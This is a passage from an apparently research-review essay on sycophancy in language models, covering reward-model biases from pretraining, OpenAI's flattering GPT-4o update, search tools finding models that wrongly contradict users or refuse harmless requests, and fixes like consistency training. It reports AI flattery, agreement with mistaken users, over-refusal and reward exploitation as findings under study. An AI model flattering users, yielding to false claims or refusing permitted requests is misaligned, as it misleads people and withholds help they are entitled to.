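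In the paper's tests, a panel of four reward models had about the same variance as a panel of 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too pessimistic because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, so any mistakes that model made count as errors shared by the whole panel.

### Love, freedom and the base model

Developers choose a base model, the language model from which reward-model training starts. Base models differ in data, design and much else, whereas pretraining seeds differ by chance. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

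Exhaustive token search gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a complete answer. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without relying on a sample. In earlier work with the method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom".

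To measure such differences more systematically, the researchers used a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words by theme. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers scored nouns from the dictionary as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the reward models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

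These preferences are relative, since both groups of models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten reward models were not all trained on the same preference data, so their differences could have come from the labels. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the words before any reward-model training. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

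They also worked out which reward would turn one language model into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the formula for an optimised policy implies a reward proportional to log(q/p), up to a constant. That ratio can be extreme for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · log(q/p)

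For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. This result comes from one question, but it makes it unlikely that the gap is a quirk of two small models.

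In the most direct test, the researchers trained reward models from the two small base models, Gemma and Llama, on identical comparisons with identical settings. On a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in agency and communion was widest at the start, then narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. When they trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, more data left a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome it. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others.

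Another team's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that this term may have preserved the base model's values too. The result therefore doesn't show that the influence of pretraining survives any amount of data.

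The training experiments cover two value dimensions and mainly two base families, and the researchers expect that correcting many values at once could take more data. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may leave more of the base model intact than full training would. One-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever are also very different from business advice. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so the result shows where a reward can come from when the labels don't determine it, but not that the reward is bad.

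Other work also suggests that the base model matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers written by their own base model, or its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, even after separating out the effect of the preference data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a psychological model of polite speech to policies at successive stages of training. It found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

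### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including one that ranked first on RewardBench 2. To test for sycophancy, they chose questions that each model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model scored that answer highest.

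| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the base model probably accounts for much of the spread between 24% and 43%, though two of them also differ greatly in size. Preference training seems to matter at least as much, since the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27 percentage points, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 7. Each reward model was tested only on questions it could answer, so the questions vary from row to row and small gaps mean little.

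Some of the apparent agreement in the table may be instability. The DeBERTa model had answered all of its questions correctly without a suggestion, but it chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user proposed it. Adding any suggestion evidently disturbed its rankings. The Allen AI model more clearly favoured agreement, since it almost always kept the right answer when the user endorsed it and gave it up more than half the time when the user did not.

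Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five models. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The order of the options also affected scores. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers. Several newer models had been trained on data curated to remove that preference, and they penalised length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. This overcorrection resembles the one Bharadwaj and colleagues saw after adding one-sided training pairs.

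A simple correction reduced several of these biases. For length, the researchers averaged a reward model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before computing the score. The same method worked for expressions of doubt and, in three of the models, for position. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

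Removing the direction for agreement did not work for sycophancy. It made the reward models agree less with mistaken users, but it also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model. We would expect this overlap if agreeing and being correct went together in the training data, but an overlap inherited from pretraining would look the same.

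Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models from the same base model on overlapping subsets of a dataset, so that 20 were trained on any given pair and 5 were not. They compared how well the two groups predicted the rater's choice. In PRISM, which mixes answers from many language models, the reward models learned to favour the style of the models that raters usually liked. When a rater went against that pattern, reward models that had not been trained on the pair did much worse on it, while those that had been did only moderately worse.

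The reward models had memorised many exceptions while still following the general rule. A reward model might do the same with a handful of bad business plans among thousands of good ones.

### Whether pretraining supplies flattery

Pretraining partly determines how reward models judge responses where the labels leave the answer open, but none of these comparisons shows that it makes them favor flattery. The differences between Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining seeds arose by chance and had no consistent direction. Most of Verhoeven and colleagues' sycophancy measures made little difference to how well the reward models predicted raters' choices. Length, willingness to comply with a request and which model wrote the response mattered more.

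A reward model that prefers words of communion does not necessarily prefer pleasing people, since valuing friendship is different from telling a friend that his plan is sound. The little evidence available suggests that the two preferences are not connected. A Qwen-based reward model had the strongest preference for communion in Christian and colleagues' experiments, and a Qwen-based one agreed least with mistaken users in Fein and colleagues' tests. This evidence is weak because the models were different generations and sizes of Qwen with different preference training.

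Comparing base models could also miss a tendency towards flattery. If human text generally rewards agreement, every base model may have learned the same tendency, and reward models built on them would agree about the kiosk. A better test would train reward models from several base models on comparisons where the more helpful response is always the more pleasing one, then have them score both praise and frank warnings given in response to bad plans. Higher scores for praise from all of them would suggest a cause the base models share, while different results would show how much the choice of base model matters.

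## What released models show

Pretraining, imitation and several rewards all shape a released model, so its behaviour is harder to trace to one cause than that of a reward model trained for an experiment. But it shows how a model trained with a reward based partly on approval behaves with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release the next day and watched early use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

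OpenAI first blamed itself, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weights on these signals shape the result. The update changed memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), the freshness of the data and the use of user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

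A thumbs-up carries less information than a comparison. A kiosk owner who likes an answer praising his plan never sees the warning he might have received instead. He is also rating an answer about his own plan, long before the beach closes for the season. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it has not published a breakdown of the ratings that would show whether users approved of flattery about bad plans or only of deserved warmth.

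The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the outcomes, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

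OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. They were a weak check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same kind of signal it was built from. Wider use contradicted the test results within two days, and user feedback helped change OpenAI's mind. A single compliment can look deserved to someone rating one reply, but a user who gets the same compliment for a bad idea has seen a case that separates flattery from deserved praise, and is in a better position to judge the model.

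OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

The episode can't isolate a cause, because several things changed at once. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that the old reward scores praise for the kiosk 1 point below a warning, and that each of three changes raises the score for praise by 0.4. With a base policy that agrees 30% of the time and β = 5, the formula for an optimised policy gives these rates of agreement:

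| Changes included | Lead of praise over the warning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.3% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 14% |
| All three | +0.2 | 54% |

A developer testing the changes one at a time would see a rise from 0.3% to 2% and might well accept it. After the release, dropping any one change would reduce agreement from 54% to 14%, so the developer could attribute 40 of the 54 points to any of the three. Measuring their separate and combined effects would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI's accounts don't include sycophancy rates for any version, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs data plausibly contributed, but the published evidence doesn't show how much, or that they would have caused the problem alone.

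### Models that contradict users who are right

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like the opposite fault. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. It rejected 2+5=7 in all 20 tries when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of 20 when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

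Their explanation starts with how developers assemble post-training data, which comes in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a false premise. A chunk demonstrates the behaviour but rarely shows when not to use it, so the model learns when to apply it partly from incidental features that the chunk's prompts share, such as a format or a turn of phrase.

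To find such failures, the researchers built a search tool called SURF. It starts with a written description of a fault, for example contradicting a user who is right, and a large stock of prompt attributes such as "uses formal vocabulary". It then repeats a cycle:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
2. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault.
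3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases found so far and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept cases that contain it.
4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to those weights, so the prompts drift towards whatever triggers the fault.

Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 such searches in parallel, for 5 to 15 rounds each, and took the 75 best finds. This is the share of those finds that did show the fault:

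| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% |

At the usual settings, each figure describes the 75 prompts that scored worst from a pool of 27,000 to 81,000, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The search found many failures in Haiku 4.5 (52%) and few in Opus 4.5 (9%). The attributes also came from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which may have made that model's faults easier to find.

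However, when the researchers reworded each search's top 45 prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the same failure usually recurred in tens of percent of answers. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures much rarer in Claude models. All the tests used single prompts rather than conversations.

A second tool, TURF, traces a fault back to training data. It can be used on Tülu 3 because Ai2 released the model's data. One language model lists attributes of the faulty answer without being given a description of the fault, and a second picks the attributes most responsible. TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar attributes of answers in the training data and counts the features shared by the prompts for those answers. The suspected trigger is the most common of these features that also appears in the failing prompt. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote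 unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset.

Matches like this are correlations, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. One of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to challenge users and be less sycophantic. Around 250 of them ask about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers deny the claim. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the false-invention examples reduced these wrongful denials, and so did adding questions about true inventions with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the anti-sycophancy dataset reduced wrongful denials further, so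 more than one group of examples contributed to them.

The false-invention examples are ambiguous training data. They fit both "deny false claims" and "deny claims phrased this way", and a question about a true invention distinguishes the two. Human approval was not involved, since the model was only imitating answers. The ablations establish a cause for this fault in this part of training, but they did not include a full round of reinforcement learning. In the released Tülu 3 models, later stages strengthened some such habits and weakened others, but did not remove them. The training data for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are private, so nobody outside the companies can run the same check on those models.

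A model that disputes a correct user makes the same kind of error as one that agrees with a mistaken user, because in both cases something other than the facts determines whether it agrees. Training against sycophancy using only examples in which the user is mistaken therefore risks the kind of overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw in reward models. A test containing only mistaken users would not reveal the problem.

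### Whether sycophancy starts before preference training

Developers and researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues provided much of the evidence for that view. The main evidence against it comes from an earlier paper by Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They wrote prompts in which a user introduces herself, states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two positions. Larger models sided with the user more often, and models that had only been pretrained did so about as often as models trained with RLHF. The researchers attributed this to imitation, since people who talk to each other online often share views and a model trained to continue text will therefore predict agreement.

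In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist reported a different result from running one of these tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to do so, and the rate did not increase with size across the base models. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, although only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning.

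One of the original researchers suggested that the two teams had measured agreement differently. Nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with the other measure and got much the same result. A small difference in prompt wording also made little difference. That leaves differences in pretraining text as a likely explanation, but nobody in the exchange could test it. Yao and colleagues report that Google researchers also found sycophancy in base models of 62 billion parameters or more, and that instruction tuning increased it.

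Yao and colleagues argue that such results conflict partly because the word covers two behaviours and partly because counting changed answers mixes two quantities, the gap and the push. Their test uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly unaided. The gap is the model's lead, in log-odds, for its own answer over a wrong one. The push is how much that lead shrinks when the prompt claims that the wrong answer is correct. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A push of 2 overturns a gap of 1 but not a gap of 5, so a model can change its answer less often just because its gaps are larger.

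Every base model tested already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons, five model families and four datasets, released models ranked the claims in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training also made the margin by which models favored their own answers 2 to 20 times as large. As a result, released models changed their answers less often than base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim generally influenced them no less.

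In conversation, the post-trained models adopted a user's wrong answer on 12–52% of questions when the user gave it along with the question, and on 61–100% when the user gave it after the model had answered correctly. Most of them gave up high-confidence answers nearly as readily as low-confidence ones, though Qwen2.5 Instruct adopted the user's answer on only about a quarter of the questions where its confidence was highest. The researchers conclude that models learn to defer to claims in pretraining and to give in to users in post-training. Tülu 3 gave in to bare objections most often after the imitation stage, and preference training then made it do so less. All these results concern single-letter answers, mostly from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

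*Don't Blame The Preferences* runs three tests on three open models at every stage. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it shares the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, with 50% as the neutral point. The third averages several measures of social sycophancy, such as validating people who most readers thought were in the wrong.

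| Test and model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
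| Social: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The imitation stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. In each model, the datasets that most strongly activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy all came from the imitation stage.

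OLMo 3's rise on rebuttals was small compared with the near-tripling under bare doubt described earlier. These rebuttals were stronger and included reasons and citations, which left less room for an increase.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied far more models, 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured yielding as how much more often the model reversed that verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark. In most lines, yielding appeared before post-training, and it then moved up or down by a median of 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when the developers began mixing instructions and answers into the later part of pretraining. In Apertus,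 a Swiss open model, it stayed low until the imitation stage. These results fit poorly with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly do not yield, perhaps partly because some "base" models have already trained on assistant-style dialogue.

Post-training had a clearer effect on which answers a model reverses when the user disagrees. One prompt described someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model. Both models were trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base.

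Huang and Cai predicted on which questions each released model would yield to pressure, starting from the earlier model's answers without pressure. For six released models, adding the checkpoint after preference training as a predictor removed 85–98% of the remaining error. Adding the base model instead removed at most 15%, and adding the best related model from the same base removed at most 44%. Some of the preference checkpoint's advantage is unsurprising because it comes near the end of training. Even so, preference training can greatly change which users get bad advice while barely changing the average.

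Together, the later studies support Perez and colleagues' evidence that a model can learn to agree with a stated opinion by imitating text, without any reward for approval. Rewarding approval may still be partly responsible, because much of the text that newer models imitate comes from earlier assistants that had gone through preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this for its imitation data, and pretraining data gathered since the arrival of ChatGPT probably contain such text too. Such text can't explain Perez and colleagues' own result, which predates widespread chatbot text. The GPT-4o episode is also evidence against blaming pretraining alone. OpenAI's updates of this kind involve new post-training, so the sudden rise in flattery probably came from there. This is consistent with the amplification theorem, in which a change in the reward enlarges a tendency already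 present in the base policy.

### How sycophantic recent models are

The final version of SmolLM3 scores 43% on one test and 92% on another in the table above, so no single rate describes a model. The same researchers also gave the three final models 20 prompts containing plausible but misguided beliefs, and had a language model grade the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The averages were only 22 to 27. Part of the difference may be because the opinion test forces a choice between two positions, whereas an open reply can sympathise with the user and still correct them.

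These models are small, but larger ones seem to have the same problem. Yao and colleagues repeated the non-conversational part of their test on Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, and claims in the prompt still influenced them.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which the company calls "wet blanket" responses, became slightly more common. These results don't show that reducing sycophancy caused the increase, but a drop in agreement is easier to interpret when a developer also reports how the model treats people whose plans are good. Anthropic has since released newer models.

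## Experiments that train on deliberately ambiguous examples

Researchers can study what a model learns from ambiguous data by making the data ambiguous on purpose. They pick two rules of behaviour, train a model only on cases where both rules call for the same action, and then test it on cases where the rules call for different actions. The test shows which rule the model's inductive bias favours.

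The best-known early example is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct in every training level.

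### Users who are always right

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a close counterpart for sycophancy in *Selective Generalization* (2025). They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisors (GCDs). The GCD of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, so for 48 and 18 it is 6.

The examples came in two formats. In one, a user asks for a GCD and the assistant works it out. In the other, a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The proposal is always correct and the assistant always confirms it enthusiastically, so no example is sycophantic, but every confirmation fits both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". The problems without a proposal don't help distinguish these rules, because they contain nothing to confirm. The model only imitated the answers, and nobody rated them, so the experiment tests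 ambiguity without any reward for approval.

To test the model, the researchers had users propose wrong answers. They counted how often the model confirmed these answers, but only on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This excluded cases where the model might, for example, confirm that the GCD of 48 and 18 is 8 because it didn't know the right answer.

Training made the model better at GCD problems and at finding remainders, a step in calculating GCDs that the data never mentioned explicitly. But the model also confirmed more wrong answers about GCDs, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. This increase was larger for other mathematics than for capitals and medicine.

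Training seems to have strengthened agreement most on topics close to the examples. The two simplest accounts don't fit the results. A model that had learned to confirm whatever the user proposes should do so on every topic, while one that had learned to confirm proposals about GCDs should respond to proposals about capital cities as it did before training.

The condition on knowledge works less well for arithmetic. If the test covers every question the trained model can answer, it includes some the model has only just learned. The model may prefer those correct answers to the alternatives by only a small margin, and Yao and colleagues' work suggests that a user can more easily overturn an answer with a small margin. These questions could account for part of the rise on mathematics. They are less likely to explain the rise on capital cities, because practising GCDs does not teach the model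 geography.

The results also varied widely between runs, with wide 95% confidence intervals for every method, including plain training on the arithmetic data. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that this model's generalisation from the data is highly variable. When they trained Qwen3 8B on openly harmful medical advice in a companion experiment, the runs differed little. We would expect more variation when the data fit more than one rule, because small random differences in training can then determine which one the model learns, as pretraining seeds did in Eisenstein and colleagues' work. The arithmetic and medical experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation, but the variation means that a single run on the arithmetic data is weak evidence.

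### Adding users who are wrong

The obvious remedy is to add examples that distinguish between the possible interpretations. Developers often cannot write corrections for every topic, and Azarbal and colleagues tested the remedy under that restriction. Their added examples covered only capital cities and made up less than a quarter of the training data. In each one, a user names the wrong capital and the assistant says it is wrong.

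Mixing these corrections into the arithmetic data did not prevent the wider sycophancy. The model fitted the corrections but did not reliably correct users elsewhere. Only corrections about GCDs protected it against sycophancy on GCD problems. This isn't surprising, since the capital-city examples rule out "confirm whatever the user proposes" but fit both "correct users who are wrong" and "correct users about capitals and confirm everything else".

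Giving the added examples more weight in training could prevent the unwanted behaviour, but the model then learned less of what the main data were meant to teach. All seven methods compared showed some version of this trade-off between capability and alignment.

An artificial task shows the role of topic more clearly. The researchers taught a Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories of 15 words each. Once the model did this perfectly, they changed the colours for words about positive emotions and trained it on those words alone. It learned the change, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from a second category to the new training data restored the correct colours for that word but did little for the rest. Adding five words from that category also improved accuracy on categories missing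 from the new data. The model can easily memorise a single exception, but the broader rule explains the data better when there are several related ones.

The best method in the comparison was simple. The researchers trained the model on the main data as usual and penalised it for drifting from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the added examples. One likely reason this works better than training the model to imitate the added examples is that the penalty compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next word, while a written answer shows only one acceptable reply.

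The strongest evidence for the KL penalty comes from the medical-advice experiment. Its aim was to confine the bad advice to medical questions, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A separate group found that the penalty had the same advantage over mixing on the same medical data. Longer training with the penalty reduced the trade-off further. Any ranking of methods is less certain in the arithmetic experiment because the intervals are wide.

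Like Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty, a KL penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the original model already had. Safe LoRA, a more elaborate method, uses the difference between a model's instruction-tuned and base versions as a guide to what is safe. It did poorly against sycophancy. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning had increased sycophancy, which would make that difference a bad guide.

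Other researchers have tried inoculation on the same arithmetic data. Inoculation changes the instructions given with the examples, while consistency training changes where the separating cases come from.

### The same answer whatever the user believes

Consistency training first records the model's answer to a clean prompt, which is a question with no hint of the user's opinion. It then adds an opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to give the same answer. This creates an example that separates answering the question from agreeing with the user, without anyone having to write or rate an answer.

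Training a model on its own answers also avoids teaching it an older model's weaknesses and outdated guidelines, a risk that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They compared the two sources of answers on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training each model on its own fresh answers reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for the smallest.

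They also tried enforcing consistency in the network's internal activity. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, they recorded this activity on the clean prompt and copied it into the same network as it read the prompt with the user's opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activity at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the opinion seems to affect the answer through many layers. Training the network to reproduce the clean activity without copying reduced sycophancy about as much as training on answers did.

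Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a fixed set of recorded answers encourages memorisation. In their method, the model being trained (the student) answers the prompt that contains the opinion. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) then reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For each token, the penalty is

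δ = log π_student(token, given the prompt with the opinion) − log π_teacher(token, given the clean prompt)

Suppose the user insists on answer C, and the student gives C a probability of 60% while the teacher gives it 10%. Then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. Averaged over the student's answers, δ is the KL divergence between student and teacher. The student writes new answers at every step, so training keeps correcting its current mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning uses recorded answers, which show the student only what the teacher would have written.

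Han and colleagues trained three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on about 14,000 pairs of prompts, then tested them on 6,000 other multiple-choice questions in the same format. On average, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning on recorded answers, and 8.1% after the new method. Supervised fine-tuning also damaged some other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics score by 28 points. The new method largely avoided such losses.

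In both papers, the opinions added to the training prompts are always wrong. When the model knows the right answer, the training pairs therefore fit "ignore the user's opinion" and "reject the user's opinion" equally well. The pairs can distinguish these rules only on questions where the model would have made the user's mistake anyway. The sycophancy scores don't distinguish them, since they count only agreement with wrong suggestions. Including correct user opinions in both the training pairs and the test would guard against the wrongful denials that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3.

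A more basic limit is that the method treats the model's first answer as the standard. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already behaves badly. They used the GCD experiment's design to make larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, sycophantic, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some resembled Irpan and colleagues' methods. In others, the model generated, scored or revised its own answers and was then trained on the results.

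Only 25% of the 174 runs in the main sycophancy comparison reduced sycophancy. Matching internal activity raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and training on answers to clean prompts raised it by 10 points. The same methods greatly reduced other faults that the researchers had trained into models, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers tended to follow a fixed template of validation and praise, while the exploits varied widely.

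They attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. Ordinary models usually answer clean prompts well, whereas a model already trained to be sycophantic may give sycophantic answers even to those. This may be right, but their own example of a clean prompt asks for the GCD of 56 and 21, which gives the model no claim to agree with. It is not obvious how training on answers to such a prompt would strengthen agreement.

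In the self-training methods, sycophancy seems to depend on which answers the model trains on. It fell by 0.7 points when a model trained on the first answer it produced, but rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its answers before training on them. Selecting answers with a public Skywork reward model also increased sycophancy.

The starting model made a large difference too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute this protection to RLHF. But the two versions differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison can't show which part of it helped.

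For the kiosk owner, the clean prompt might present his plan as a stranger's. If the model would warn a stranger about a beach that closes every summer, consistency training can teach it to warn him too. But if the model also praises strangers' bad plans, the two answers already match, so the training won't correct the praise.

### Training on ties

Consistency training works on the policy's answers. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) instead propose adding ties to the preference data. Ties are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways, and they pick the winner of each pair at random.

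In the running example, a tie might be two equally sound verdicts on the bicycle van, one warm and one plain. If each wins half the time, the two-weight model needs σ(b) = 0.5, so b = 0. The good plans still require a + b = 2, so the weights are (2, 0). Honest criticism of the kiosk then wins 88% of the time, although the data contain no bad plans. Unlike training on the one-sided pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added, training on a tie also has a natural stopping point, because the random labels cause no average change in the weights once the two answers score equally.

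Moya and colleagues also argue that more data of the usual kind can't replace ambiguous examples. They study spurious features, which accompany quality without contributing to it. In a linear approximation of DPO, the fitted weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers and Σ measures how those differences vary together. They prove that a spurious feature generally receives some weight if chosen answers contain more of it on average or if it varies with quality. Both μ and Σ are properties of the data source, so drawing more pairs from the same source doesn't change them.

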